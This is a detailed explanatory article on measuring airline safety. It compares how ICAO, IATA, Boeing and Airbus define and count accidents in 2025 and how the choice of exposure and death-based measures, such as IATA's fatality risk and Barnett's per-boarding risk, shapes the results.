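# Measuring aviation safety with accident rates, precursor events and leading indicators

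## Why airline safety is hard to measure

Measuring airline safety means estimating how likely a flight is to end in death, injury or the loss of the aircraft, and whether that likelihood is rising or falling. The usual method is to divide the number of accidents by the number of flights. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which covers most large jets in civil use, the rate of fatal accidents in 2016–2025 was 60% lower than in the previous ten years.

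As fatal airline accidents become rarer, the remaining risk gets harder to measure. In July 2026 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, reported that airlines made about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025. Those flights had 85 accidents, four of them fatal, or about one fatal accident per 9.5 million flights. One more fatal accident would have raised the year's fatal accident rate by a quarter.

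The number of deaths varies more from year to year than the number of accidents. Deaths rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025, although fatal accidents fell from ten to four. Most of the 2025 deaths came from one crash. On 12 June, an Air India Boeing 787 lost power and crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground (*Mixed Results*, AeroSafety World, 2026). Without that crash, the total would have been 127, and ICAO would have reported a fall of more than half instead of a rise of almost a third. Deaths had risen even more the year before, to about four times the 72 counted in 2023 (ICAO, 2025).

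None of this necessarily means that flying became more or less dangerous. Under the Poisson model, the standard probability model for counts of rare, independent events, a constant risk that averages seven fatal accidents a year will produce ten or more in about one year out of six, and four or fewer about as often. Airbus' *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025) records no fatal accidents for Western-built jets in 2023 and four in 2024. Airbus counted three in 2025. Its *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) cautions against reading much into a single year and relies on a ten-year moving average, which is steadier but responds slowly when the risk changes.

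### The basic terms

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which ICAO operates, defines the events that states must investigate. The first three terms below follow its definitions, and the other five are used by people who compile safety figures.

| Term | Meaning | Example from a landing |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | An occurrence in the operation of an aircraft that kills or seriously injures someone, damages the aircraft structurally, or leaves it missing | The tail strikes the runway and the rear fuselage needs major repair |
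| Serious incident | An occurrence with a high probability of an accident that did not become one | The aircraft runs off the end of the runway and stops on grass, undamaged |
| Incident | Any occurrence short of an accident that affects, or could affect, safe operation | A tyre bursts under braking and the aircraft stops on the runway |
| Precursor | An event or condition that lies on a path to an accident and happens more often than the accident | The aircraft touches down too fast and needs more runway to stop |
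| Exposure | The amount of activity that gave accidents a chance to happen | The landing itself, which adds one to the year's total of landings |
| Rate | The number of events divided by the exposure | Overruns per million landings |
| Lagging indicator | A measure of harm that has already happened | Last year's number of damaging overruns |
| Leading indicator | A measure of conditions or events thought to change before the accident rate does | The share of this month's landings that used nearly all the runway |

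An accident and a serious incident differ only in their result, according to a note in Annex 13 reproduced in SKYbrary's *Reportable Incidents* (2026). To classify an incident as serious, an investigator therefore has to judge how likely an accident was, even though none happened. AAIA, Hong Kong's accident investigation authority, imagines the most credible way the incident could have escalated, then asks how effective the remaining defences were. If few or none remained, it considers the probability of an accident high. Other investigators work from examples. The list in the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004) includes a near collision that called for an avoiding manoeuvre, a landing on a closed or occupied runway, and fuel low enough for the pilot to declare an emergency.

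Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the kind of accident its user wants to prevent. An airline trying to avoid repair bills will treat a runway excursion (an aircraft leaving the end or side of the runway) as harm already done, while an airline trying to prevent deaths will treat it as a warning. ICAO counted seven accidents involving runway excursions in 2025, only one of them fatal. Leading indicators are also only thought to change before the accident rate does. SKYbrary's *Safety Performance Monitoring and Measurement* equates leading with proactive and lagging with reactive, but whether a proactive indicator changes before the accident rate still has to be tested.

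### Who publishes the figures, and who uses them

Four organisations produce most of the worldwide statistics. ICAO's annual Safety Report covers scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes heavier than 5,700 kg. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), a trade body of more than 370 airlines that carry some 85% of the world's air traffic, uses its own definition of an accident, which includes a threshold for the cost of the damage. Boeing's summary, published every year since 1969, covers jets above 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) but excludes aircraft from Russian and Chinese manufacturers for lack of operating data. Airbus covers Western-built jets with more than 40 passengers, and records only fatal accidents and hull losses, meaning aircraft destroyed or beyond economic repair. Because their scopes and definitions differ, ICAO counts four fatal accidents in 2025, IATA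 counts eight, and Boeing and Airbus count three each.

All four compilers depend on the findings of national investigators, such as the British branch already mentioned and the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, which examine one event at a time. Boeing takes its accident data from government reports where these exist, and otherwise from operators, manufacturers and the press. Often no adequate report exists. IATA looked at investigations from 2019 to 2023 and found that states had completed only 63% of the reports in line with their treaty obligations. The share was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States and 19% in Africa. An accident without a report is usually still counted, but its cause can remain unknown, and both manufacturers may exclude accidents on that ground. Their 2025 figures omit the Air India crash for this reason.

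Organizations that publish accident statistics also have an interest in the results. IATA compares airlines that have passed its safety audit with those that have not. Airbus, which sells new aircraft, charts accident rates by aircraft generation, and the newest generation has the lowest rate. Both comparisons may be sound, but readers should take these interests into account.

People use these figures for different purposes. Regulators want to know where to direct inspections and new rules, and ICAO intends its data to help member states set priorities in their national safety plans. In the United States, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, assigns every fatal accident to one principal category, partly to find out whether its earlier safety measures worked. Manufacturers look for weaknesses in a design or in how crews use it. Insurers have to price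 the loss of an aircraft even when everyone survives. Passengers care about the chance of dying on their next flight and have no reason to care about repair costs.

Fatal accident rates are hardest to use for a single airline, because it has so few fatal accidents. At ICAO's 2025 rate, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would expect one in about 18 years. Its safety manager could work a whole career without one, and could not tell from that record whether the airline was safe or lucky. ICAO therefore advises organisations to track more frequent events against a baseline. The worked example in its safety management manual, which Uniting Aviation reproduces, starts from 100 runway excursions per million movements (take-offs or landings).

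### Relevance against frequency

The accidents people want to prevent, especially fatal ones, are too rare to give a precise measure of airline safety. Incidents are much more common, but their number may not rise and fall with the number of accidents.

Fatal accidents are scarce even over ten years. Boeing records 31 in its worldwide fleet from 2016 to 2025, spread over 15 categories of cause. Loss of control in flight and runway excursions have six each. Mid-air collision and controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, have one each. A single collision is not enough to show whether the risk of mid-air collision is growing.

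Percentages based on few accidents can also mislead. The National Research Council's *Causes of Incidents and Accidents* (1998), part of an American study of aircraft certification, found that the share of aircraft losses due primarily to maintenance was more than three times as high in 1987–1996 as over the whole period since 1959. The apparent increase was based on three recent accidents, each with several causes. It would have disappeared if investigators had named a different primary cause in two of them.

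Counting all accidents, fatal or not, gives a larger sample. Boeing lists 306 for the same ten years, about ten times the number of fatal accidents, so the rate fluctuates less. But it no longer measures the risk of a fatal accident. Of the 36 accidents that Boeing lists for 2025, 16 happened on landing, and ten of those were tail strikes with no reported injuries. If pilots had avoided all ten, the accident count would have fallen by more than a quarter without saving a life. Landing does deserve attention, since it takes up about 1% of flight time and accounts for 35% of fatal accidents, but the most common landing accidents are generally not the kind that kill people.

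Incidents are the next step down the scale, and the National Research Council uses the example of a landing to argue for studying them. Equipment trouble, unexpected weather and a crew that has lost track of its situation combine to make the aircraft take longer than usual to slow down. On a runway of the minimum length with water at the end, the result could be a catastrophe, followed by a full review of procedures. If the runway ends in a grassy field, the aircraft may roll onto it with minor damage, and the matter stays within the industry. On a much longer runway, the aircraft stops safely and perhaps nobody files a report. The hazard is the same in all three cases, but an accident count includes only the first, so it depends on the local terrain as well as the quality of the flying.

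The argument assumes that accidents and incidents arise from the same chains of events, and there is some evidence for this. Investigations of American aircraft losses have found just under four links in the chain on average, and as many as 20. One link can be the difference between an incident and an accident. But the council said only that many incidents share these chains with accidents, not that all do. It noted that some accidents are unique and reveal little about future hazards, while some incidents that look trivial are potential disasters. A raw count of incidents does not distinguish these from the ones that really are trivial.

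A second difficulty is that incidents are recorded less consistently than accidents. Accidents are visible, and states investigate them with care. Whether an incident enters a database often depends on the pilot or controller involved, who may have something to lose by reporting it. Organisations also define "incident" differently. One manufacturer's records held 2,032 incidents over ten years for a quarter of the world's large transport aircraft, more events than any accident file could provide, but the council warned that a manufacturer may record mainly the incidents in which aircraft systems played a part. If reports double in a year, either the hazard has grown or people have become more willing to report it, and these call for opposite reactions.

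Recorded flight data avoid part of this difficulty. The council suggested that airlines routinely use flight recorders to monitor stopping distance, which would reveal the slow stop on the long runway even if the crew were reluctant to report it. It is still unclear how well a long stopping distance predicts the chance of a fatal overrun, and for most operational measures the link to fatal accidents is the hardest thing to establish.

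Someone who has to produce a safety figure, or judge one, therefore has a series of tasks, and mistakes in the early ones carry through to the later ones:

1. Decide which events count as accidents.
2. Choose the exposure to divide them by, such as flights, hours or passengers.
3. Estimate a rate from a handful of accidents and state how uncertain it is.
4. Tell a real trend from chance.
5. Work out whether the records of two airlines or countries differ enough to justify a ranking.
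6. Count near misses, and judge how far the count reflects reporting habits.
7. Test whether minor incidents predict crashes.
8. Choose operational indicators and set the levels at which they trigger action.
9. Model how precursors become accidents.
10. Show that a failure is rare before it has happened, as the developers of driverless cars must.
11. Apply the same reasoning to general-purpose AI models, whose worst failures have little or no record to count.
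12. Decide which claims the resulting figures can support.

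## Deciding what counts as an accident

Airlines had 85 accidents in 2025 by ICAO's count, 51 by IATA's and 36 by Boeing's. Between 2024 and 2025, fatal accidents fell according to ICAO and rose according to IATA. The three organizations use different rules for which flights to include, which events on those flights are accidents, and what to do when the cause of a crash is still unknown.

| 2025 | ICAO | IATA | Boeing | Airbus |
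|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights covered | Scheduled commercial flights, aeroplanes over 5,700 kg | All commercial flights, jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg | Jets over 60,000 lb, except Russian- and Chinese-built types | Jets with more than 40 passengers, revenue flights only |
| Flights (millions) | 38 | 38.7 | 33.1 | 35.2 |
| Accidents | 85 | 51 | 36 | Not counted |
| Fatal accidents (2024 in brackets) | 4 (10) | 8 (7) | 3 | 3 (4) |
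| Hull losses | Not given | Rate dropped in 2025 | 6 | 6 |
| Deaths on board | Not given separately | 394 | 67 | 67 |
| Deaths outside the aircraft | Not given separately | 35 | 16 | 16 |
| All deaths | 387 | 429 | 83 | 83 |
| Air India 171 | Included | Included | Left out | Left out |

The first two columns come from ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* and IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). The death tolls for Airbus are sums of the figures in Airbus's descriptions of individual accidents.

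### Which flights belong in the count

IATA has the widest scope, counting any commercial flight under an air operator's certificate (a state's licence to carry passengers or cargo for pay), even a chartered humanitarian mission or an empty repositioning flight. Four of the eight fatal accidents it counted involved jets. Air India 171 crashed at Ahmedabad, a PSA Airlines regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington, a UPS MD-11 freighter lost an engine on take-off from Louisville, and a Boeing 747 freighter veered off the runway in Hong Kong and struck a ground vehicle.

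The other four involved turboprops, whose engines drive propellers. One was an Antonov An-24 that flew into the ground, killing 48 people. The other three killed a total of 38 people on board. Boeing and Airbus cover only jets, so their figures exclude these 86 deaths. Both also leave out Air India 171, which killed 260. Subtracting 86 and 260 from IATA's 429 leaves 83, the total that both manufacturers report.

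ICAO's figure is harder to trace, because ICAO did not name the four fatal accidents in its announcement. Air India 171 accounts for 260 of the 387 deaths, the Washington collision for 67 and the An-24 for 48, which leaves 12 for the fourth accident. The Louisville crash killed 14 people and the Hong Kong accident two, so neither matches. Boeing also lists both freighters as charter flights, and ICAO counts only scheduled ones. The fourth accident was therefore probably one of the three smaller turboprops. This reconstruction does not fully match ICAO's description, however. ICAO mentions one fatal runway excursion, which could be the Hong Kong accident, and attributes nearly 15% of deaths to mid-air collisions, although the 67 deaths in the Washington collision would be 17% of the total.

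Boeing's exclusion of aircraft built in Russia, other former Soviet states and China made no difference to its 2025 count. IATA lists five accidents to Antonovs, but all were turboprops, which Boeing omits anyway. The rule matters more for counts that span many years, and for countries whose airlines fly many such jets. Airbus says it covers Western-built aircraft, but its list of types includes the Chinese Comac C919 and the Russian Sukhoi Superjet.

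The effect of counting flights without paying passengers or cargo also depends on the period. Boeing includes ferry, training and maintenance test flights, while Airbus does not. These flights account for 42 of Boeing's 645 fatal accidents since 1959, but none in the last ten years.

### Which events are accidents

ICAO counts 34 more accidents than IATA, even though its flight scope is narrower, mainly because the two treat injuries and damage differently. Suppose a flight attendant breaks an ankle in turbulence and the aircraft lands undamaged. Under Annex 13 a broken bone is a serious injury, unless it is a simple fracture of a finger, toe or the nose, so ICAO counts this as an accident. Boeing excludes non-fatal injuries from turbulence. IATA counts an injury only if it is fatal.

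If nobody dies, IATA requires the loss of the aircraft or major structural damage costing more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's hull reserve value (a measure of what it is worth), whichever is lower. Its published definition requires an event to meet "all" of its criteria, including both damage and a fatal injury. Taken literally, this would exclude 43 of IATA's own 51 accidents, so IATA evidently treats the two as alternatives. It can also add an event that its accident task force considers relevant. The count does not depend on whether a state called the event an accident. Lithuania's Safety Investigation Division warns in *IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) that IATA also describes serious incidents as accidents.

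Boeing and IATA each count 36 jet accidents for 2025, but only 23 events appear on both lists when the lists are matched by date, airline and aircraft type.

Five of Boeing's 13 accidents involved a serious injury and no damage. In two of these, the crew was following a resolution advisory, an instruction from the on-board collision avoidance system to climb or descend. The other eight, which included a tail strike at Prague and a ground collision at Chicago, caused damage that Boeing considers substantial. These eight probably fell below IATA's cost threshold, but IATA does not list the events it rejects.

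IATA's 13 include Air India 171 and two jets below Boeing's weight limit. The other ten are types that Boeing covers, including several Airbus A321s and a Boeing 747-8. Boeing does not explain why it omits these ten, but its definition of substantial damage suggests a reason. The definition excludes dents, small punctures and damage confined to wheels, flaps or wingtips. It also excludes damage that mechanics can repair within 48 hours well enough to fly the aircraft to a repair base. Such a repair could still cost more than $1 million.

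Definitions of damage differ even where the wording is similar. The US National Transportation Safety Board does not count landing gear damage as substantial, but Boeing does. Annex 13 exempts minor damage from hail and bird strikes. Boeing's list includes one aircraft that flew through hail and another that hit swans, because Boeing judged the damage substantial in both cases.

Organisations that compile accident statistics may also apply their own rules inconsistently. Boeing excludes non-fatal injuries to people outside the aircraft, but its 2025 list includes a person on the ground at Santa Barbara who was seriously injured by jet blast. Airbus defines a fatal accident as one in which somebody is "fatally or seriously injured". By that definition, the cabin fire in Busan and the crash landing in Toronto would both be fatal, since Boeing records serious injuries in each, but Airbus counts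 them as non-fatal. Anyone checking a figure should therefore look at the list of events as well as the definition.

**Deaths outside the aircraft.** All four crew members survived the Hong Kong accident, and the two people who died were in the ground vehicle. IATA has counted such accidents as fatal only since 2023. Under its earlier rule, it would have counted seven fatal accidents in 2025. IATA still records these deaths separately and excludes them from its fatality risk, which measures the danger to people on board. The choice matters most when fatal accidents are few. Airbus reports a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for its newest jets, the fourth generation. Excluding accidents that killed only people on the ground lowers the figure to 0.02.

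Boeing and Airbus exclude sabotage, terrorism and military action, and Airbus also excludes suicide. Boeing lists its exclusion of hostile action as a departure from Annex 13. Leaving out a missile strike makes sense for an engineer looking for weaknesses in aircraft or procedures, but less so for a passenger. ICAO's goal of zero deaths covers both accidents and unlawful interference, so measuring progress towards it requires a count of unlawful interference alongside the accident count.

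Boeing counts one accident for each aeroplane involved, so a collision that destroys two airliners adds two fatal accidents to its total. The Washington collision added only one, because the other aircraft was a military helicopter. Anyone calculating how often collisions happen has to combine the paired entries first.

ICAO and Boeing both count a death as a fatal injury if it occurs within 30 days of the accident. Boeing uses the American investigators' definition of a major accident, which is one that destroys the aircraft, kills more than one person, or kills one person and substantially damages the aircraft. Five of the 36 accidents in 2025 were major by this definition.

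### The treatment of Air India 171

Boeing's summary for 2025 covers the year's deadliest crash, Air India 171, only in a note. The study group that validates and categorizes the previous year's accidents each year had placed the crash under "unknown or undetermined". Boeing leaves out every event in that category until the official investigation determines otherwise. Boeing says this exclusion fits the industry's efforts to identify and reduce high-risk categories of accident.

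That argument is reasonable for a chart of causes, since investigators can't tell from an unexplained crash which hazard needs work, but it is a poor one for a table of losses by aircraft type, because the aircraft was destroyed whatever the cause. Boeing's table lists no hull losses for the 787, a rate of 0.00 per million departures, and one hull loss with fatalities for the Airbus A350, a rate of 0.46. The A350 was lost in the January 2024 collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport, in which everyone on the Airbus escaped and five people on a coast guard aircraft died. A reader comparing the two rows would conclude that only the A350 had suffered a fatal loss.

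Boeing does not give the number of 787 departures. If it were five million, a figure assumed only for illustration, one loss would make the rate 0.20 per million departures, still below the 737 MAX's 0.27. A single crash cannot show much about the type's safety, but a rate of zero misstates its record. Including the crash would raise Boeing's ten-year worldwide total of fatal accidents only from 31 to 32, but it would raise deaths on board by more than a fifth, from 1,115 to 1,356.

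Boeing already followed this rule before the crash. The study group had also classed EgyptAir 804, an Airbus A320 lost in 2016 with 66 people on board, as unknown, and Boeing left it out. The group recently moved that accident to the fire category, and Boeing added it to the 2026 edition. Airbus, which has no reason to protect the 787's record, follows the same rule.

IATA handles the problem better because it counts accidents that it cannot classify, placing them in a category called "Other End State" that now includes Air India 171. From 2021 to 2025 that category had more deaths than any other. African airlines account for most of the accidents placed there since 2018, and IATA links this to missing or inadequate investigations. Omitting all such accidents would therefore make the regions that investigate least look safer than they are.

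By the end of November 2026, Boeing's condition for including the crash was still unmet because India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau had not issued its final report. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) gave no publication date for it. The bureau had told India's Supreme Court in July that it expected a draft around October, according to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026). On 18 November the government's lawyer told the court that the work was nearly finished. Other countries taking part in the investigation must still have a chance to comment on the draft.

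The bureau's preliminary report of July 2025 found that the fuel switches for both engines had moved to "cutoff" seconds after take-off, but did not establish why. *Air India crash probe still on* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes two main theories, an action by a pilot and an electrical or systems failure. A technical failure or an unintended action would qualify the crash for both Airbus's and Boeing's accident figures. A finding that someone acted deliberately could keep it out permanently, since Airbus excludes suicide and Boeing excludes injuries that people inflict on themselves or others.

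### Hull losses and the price of repairs

Whether an accident counts as a hull loss depends partly on the value of the aircraft as well as the severity of the damage, because the category includes any aircraft that is damaged and never repaired. If a collapsed landing gear costs $4 million to repair, an airline will usually pay for the repair on a new jet worth $50 million, but the owner of an old freighter worth $2 million will scrap it. Airbus acknowledges in its definition that damage worth repairing when an aircraft was younger may later produce a hull loss.

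Boeing's 2025 list has three landing-gear failures that caused substantial damage but no deaths or serious injuries. A 46-year-old Boeing 727 freighter in Colombia counted as a hull loss, but two Boeing 737s, aged 27 and 17, did not. The freighter's age is an obvious explanation, though the damage may have differed in ways that the one-line descriptions omit.

Boeing and Airbus both count six hull losses in 2025, but each list includes one aircraft that the other omits. Airbus does not mention the 727 on Boeing's list. It does include an Embraer ERJ-145 that burned after leaving the runway, which Boeing omits because the aircraft is too light for its list.

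The age effect distorts comparisons between old and new designs. In Airbus's ten-year averages, third-generation jets have about five times as many hull losses per flight as fourth-generation jets, but only about three times as many fatal accidents. Scrapping damaged older aircraft would produce this gap, but so could chance, because the newest jets have had so few fatal accidents. Hull losses are also a weak guide to deaths. Of the 81 hull losses that Boeing records for 2016–2025, 57 killed nobody, and seven of the 31 fatal accidents did not result in a hull loss.

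Boeing's term "destroyed" largely avoids the problem because its threshold does not fall as the aircraft ages. An aircraft counts as destroyed if repairs would have cost more than half of what a new one would cost if the type were still in production. The 727 is therefore a hull loss but not a major accident.

In 2025, IATA replaced its hull loss rates for jets and turboprops with rates for all accidents, after observing that some owners had left aircraft unrepaired for economic reasons. Economic factors can still affect the new measure, because a declared hull loss still counts as an accident and the damage threshold depends on the aircraft's value. The threshold is $400,000 for an aircraft worth $4 million, and the fixed limit of $1 million applies only to aircraft worth more than $10 million.

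IATA has not adjusted that limit for inflation since 2005. American consumer prices have risen by roughly 65% since then, so $1 million of repairs in 2025 is equivalent to about $600,000 at 2005 prices. Milder damage now qualifies as an accident, which, as IATA points out, hides some of the improvement in safety. The size of this effect is unknown, because repair costs need not follow consumer prices and the fixed limit does not apply to cheaper aircraft. The limit does not affect which fatal accidents are counted, so they provide a check on the long-term trend.

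### Matching the definition to the question

| Question | Suitable count | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How often does an airline flight kill someone? | All fatal accidents, including unexplained ones and those that kill only people outside | Show hostile acts separately |
| How dangerous is flying for the people on board? | Deaths on board | One crash can dominate a year, and the figure needs a suitable denominator |
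| Does an aircraft type have a poor record? | Fatal accidents and destroyed aircraft of that type | Include unexplained losses, and avoid hull losses when fleets differ in age |
| What will insurers have to pay? | Hull losses and costly damage | The aircraft's value belongs in this measure |
| Which hazards should a regulator address? | All accidents by category, including serious injuries | Show how many remain unclassified |

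Mixed definitions are easiest to miss when the labels match. ICAO and IATA report similar death tolls, 387 and 394, but ICAO's covers everyone killed in four accidents and IATA's covers people killed on board in eight. Mixing sources can also reverse the apparent trend. Fatal accidents fell from ten to three between 2024 and 2025 if the first figure comes from ICAO and the second from Airbus, but rose from four to eight if the first comes from Airbus and the second from IATA.

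A rate can also combine one compiler's event count with another's flight count. ICAO counted 85 accidents in 38 million flights, or 2.2 per million. Dividing the same 85 accidents by Boeing's count of 33.1 million flights gives 2.6 per million, the same as ICAO's rate for 2024, so the reported improvement would disappear.

Successive editions from one compiler may not match either. IATA revised its accident definition in 2023 and again in 2025, and it warns that its dataset differs from earlier editions. Boeing periodically audits its whole accident history and revises its departure figures. A long series should therefore come from a single edition. When comparing compilers, looking up a few borderline events in both lists helps. For 2025, Air India 171, the Hong Kong freighter and any of the fatal turboprop crashes will show most of the differences in scope.

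## Choosing what to divide by

Doubling a good measure of exposure would double the expected number of accidents if nothing else changed. Boeing's 36 accidents in 2025 come to 1.09 per million departures or 0.46 per million flight hours. Both rates are correct, but they can lead to opposite conclusions in a comparison of short and long flights.

| Exposure | What it treats as equal | Effect on comparisons |
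|---|---|---|
| Departures | Every flight, whatever its length or size | Suits comparisons of airlines, aircraft types and years |
| Flight hours | Every hour in the air | Makes long flights look safer |
| Aircraft-kilometres | Every kilometre flown | Makes long flights look safer still, because they are faster on average |
| Passenger-kilometres | Every kilometre travelled by one passenger | Has the same bias, but allows comparison with cars and trains |
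| Boardings | Every passenger who boards a flight | Gives the risk to a passenger, but one full aircraft can dominate a year |

### Risk by phase of flight

Boeing's figures for 2016–2025 show how few fatal accidents happen in cruise, where aircraft spend most of their time.

| Phase | Share of flight time | Fatal accidents | Deaths on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked or taxiing | Not included | 2 | 0 |
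| Take-off and initial climb | 2% | 7 | 194 |
| Climb | 14% | 3 | 347 |
| Cruise | 57% | 3 | 68 |
| Descent and initial approach | 23% | 1 | 71 |
| Final approach and landing | 4% | 15 | 435 |

Take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing take up 6% of flight time and account for 22 of the 31 fatal accidents. Per minute, they are about 70 times as dangerous as cruise. Boeing estimated the time shares for a 1.5-hour flight, but its 2025 totals give an average of 2.4 hours per flight. Most of the extra time is cruise, so the actual ratio is higher.

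If risk grew with distance, long flights would be over-represented among those that crashed. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined the 15 scheduled American domestic jet flights that had fatal accidents from 1987 to 2006 in *Measure for Measure* (2007). They averaged 626 miles, compared with about 750 miles for all such flights, and only one was cruising when the emergency began. Fifteen flights are too few to show that short flights are riskier, but they give no sign that long flights are.

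He concludes that every flight carries nearly the same risk, whatever its length. Flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops at Toronto and Calgary is therefore about three times as risky as flying nonstop, although the distance and hours in the air are almost the same.

Cruise does carry some risk, so longer flights are somewhat more dangerous. If the risk per minute of cruise is constant and the other phases take the same time on every flight, Boeing's figures imply that a 12-hour flight is about 1.7 times as dangerous as a one-hour flight. This estimate is based on only three cruise accidents, but it is much closer to equal risk per flight than to equal risk per hour, which would make the 12-hour flight 12 times as dangerous.

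Boeing says it uses departures because accidents correlate more strongly with them than with flight hours, aircraft in service, passenger miles or freight miles. It does not publish the correlations. They may compare operators or aircraft types over the same period. They are unlikely to be simple comparisons over time, since departures rose by 22% between the last two decades while accidents fell by about 20%.

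Changes in flight length can also create a false trend in the accident rate per hour. In Boeing's data, flights averaged 2.0 hours over the whole period since 1959 and 2.4 hours in 2025. If the risk per departure had stayed the same, the rate per hour would now be about 17% below its long-run average.

### A worked example, with a car

If a person has the same chance of being killed on a one-hour flight of 500 km as on a 12-hour flight of 10,000 km, the short flight's death rate is 12 times higher per hour and 20 times higher per passenger-kilometre. At IATA's average fatality risk for 2021–2025, 0.12 in a million, the short flight has 0.12 deaths per million hours and the long flight has 0.01. Per billion passenger-kilometres, the rates are 0.24 and 0.012. The number of passengers cancels out because it multiplies both the expected deaths and the passenger-kilometres.

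For cars, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *FY 2026 Annual Performance Plan* estimates 0.77 occupant deaths per 100 million "passenger vehicle miles" in 2024. These are miles driven by cars and similar vehicles, regardless of how many people are inside. Assuming 1.5 people per car, the risk is about 3.2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. The table also assumes an average car trip of 15 km at 50 km/h.

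| Deaths | Car trip | One-hour flight | 12-hour flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per million person-trips | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Per million person-hours | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Per billion passenger-kilometres | 3.2 | 0.24 | 0.012 |

Per trip, flying is about 2.5 times as dangerous as driving. Per hour, driving is slightly more dangerous than the short flight and 16 times as dangerous as the long one. Per kilometre, driving is 13 times as dangerous as the short flight and about 270 times as dangerous as the long one.

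The useful comparison is between two ways of making the same journey. Driving the 500 km would carry a risk of 1.6 in a million, 13 times that of the flight. The ratio of 270 applies to a 10,000 km drive, which almost nobody would make instead of flying. The flight is about as risky as 38 km of driving, so the drive to a distant airport can be more dangerous than the flight. Distance is a reasonable measure of exposure for cars because hazards occur all along the road, and developers of driverless cars use it too.

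These numbers compare worldwide flying with American driving, and the driving figures average careful and drunk drivers together. Other assumptions would change the ratios, but aircraft would still compare better with cars per kilometre than per trip.

### Measures based on deaths

A count of fatal accidents treats a crash that kills one passenger out of 300 the same as one that kills all 300. IATA's fatality risk instead weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, which IATA calls its full-loss equivalent:

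*fatality risk = (sum of full-loss equivalents) ÷ (number of flights)*

*full-loss equivalent = (people killed on board) ÷ (people on board)*

In an example by IATA, one accident kills no one on board, one kills everyone, and two each kill half. Their full-loss equivalents are 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2. If these accidents occur in three million flights, the fatality risk is 0.67 per million flights.

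The fatality risk in 2025 was 0.17 per million flights, or about 6.6 full-loss equivalents over 38.7 million flights. IATA counted eight fatal accidents, but the one in Hong Kong killed nobody on board, so the total was close to the maximum of seven. In 2024, seven fatal accidents added up to only about 2.3 full-loss equivalents. From 2024 to 2025, the number of fatal accidents rose by one, while the fatality risk almost tripled.

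IATA introduced the measure with its 2015 figures, according to Aviation Week's *IATA Unveils New Method To Assess Fatality Risk*. Barnett and Alexander Wang had already used the same formula for passengers in Flight Safety Digest's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), calling it the Q-statistic, or death risk per flight. The largest American airlines had 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million domestic flights from 1987 to 1996. Some killed as few as 1% of the passengers on board, and together they amounted to 6.63 full-loss equivalents. A passenger's risk of death per flight was therefore less than half the fatal accident rate.

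Three other measures divide deaths by people:

*death risk per boarding = (passengers killed) ÷ (passengers carried)*

*ICAO's fatality rate = (all deaths) ÷ (passengers carried)*

*FAA's fatality rate = (all deaths) ÷ (passengers and crew on board)*

Barnett's death risk per boarding is the chance that the holder of a randomly chosen boarding pass was killed on the flight. MIT's *Study* (2024) reports a risk of 1 in 13.7 million for 2018–2022. Unlike most accident counts, its count includes deliberate attacks. A journey with one connection involves two boardings and about twice the risk.

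ICAO reports 78 deaths per billion passengers in 2025, up from 65 in 2024. The 2025 rate counts 387 deaths, including people who were not passengers, such as the 19 killed on the ground at Ahmedabad. Leaving out those 19 would lower the rate to about 74. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also counts people killed on the ground, but it adds crew to the denominator.

### Averaging over flights or over passengers

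Dividing deaths by passengers gives more weight to crashes of fuller aircraft. Barnett's standard example is a Boeing 737 that hits a mountain and kills everyone on board. The failure is the same whether the aircraft carries 150 passengers or 50, but the crash with 150 adds three times as many deaths. The death count also leaves out survivors. A crash that kills all 28 people on board adds as many deaths as one that kills 28 out of 280, where good emergency procedures may have saved the rest.

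The 2025 accidents show how much the weighting matters.

| Accident | Deaths on board | Share of on-board deaths | Share of IATA's fatality risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air India 171 | 241 | 61% | 15% |
| PSA Airlines 5342 | 64 | 16% | 15% |
| Antonov An-24 | 48 | 12% | 15% |
| UPS MD-11 freighter | 3 | 1% | 15% |
| Three other turboprops | 38 | 10% | 39% |

Without Air India 171, ICAO's rate would fall from 78 to about 26, while IATA's fatality risk would fall only from 0.17 to about 0.14. The fatality risk is steadier because no accident can add more than one full-loss equivalent. But it gives a freighter with three crew as much weight as an airliner with more than 240 people on board, which makes little sense to a passenger.

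For this reason Barnett changed his mind. In 2007 he compared nine safety measures and found that only death risk per flight avoided all the problems he had identified. Barnett (2013) acknowledged in *Moving Up* that this measure assumes passengers choose flights at random. An Airbus A380 carries far more passengers than a 19-seat Beechcraft 1900, so if small aircraft crash more often, averaging over flights overstates the risk to passengers. He could not tell which flaw was worse, so he reported both measures.

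Barnett (2018), in *Airline Safety*, concluded that death risk per boarding was the better measure, and asked why it had taken him 40 years to see this. Aircraft in fatal accidents from 2008 to 2017 had carried 62 passengers on average, compared with 102 on all scheduled flights. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) quotes his later explanation that the measure "literally reflects the fraction of passengers who perished".

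The two measures are related by a simple formula:

*death risk per boarding = death risk per flight × (average load in fatal accidents ÷ average load on all flights)*

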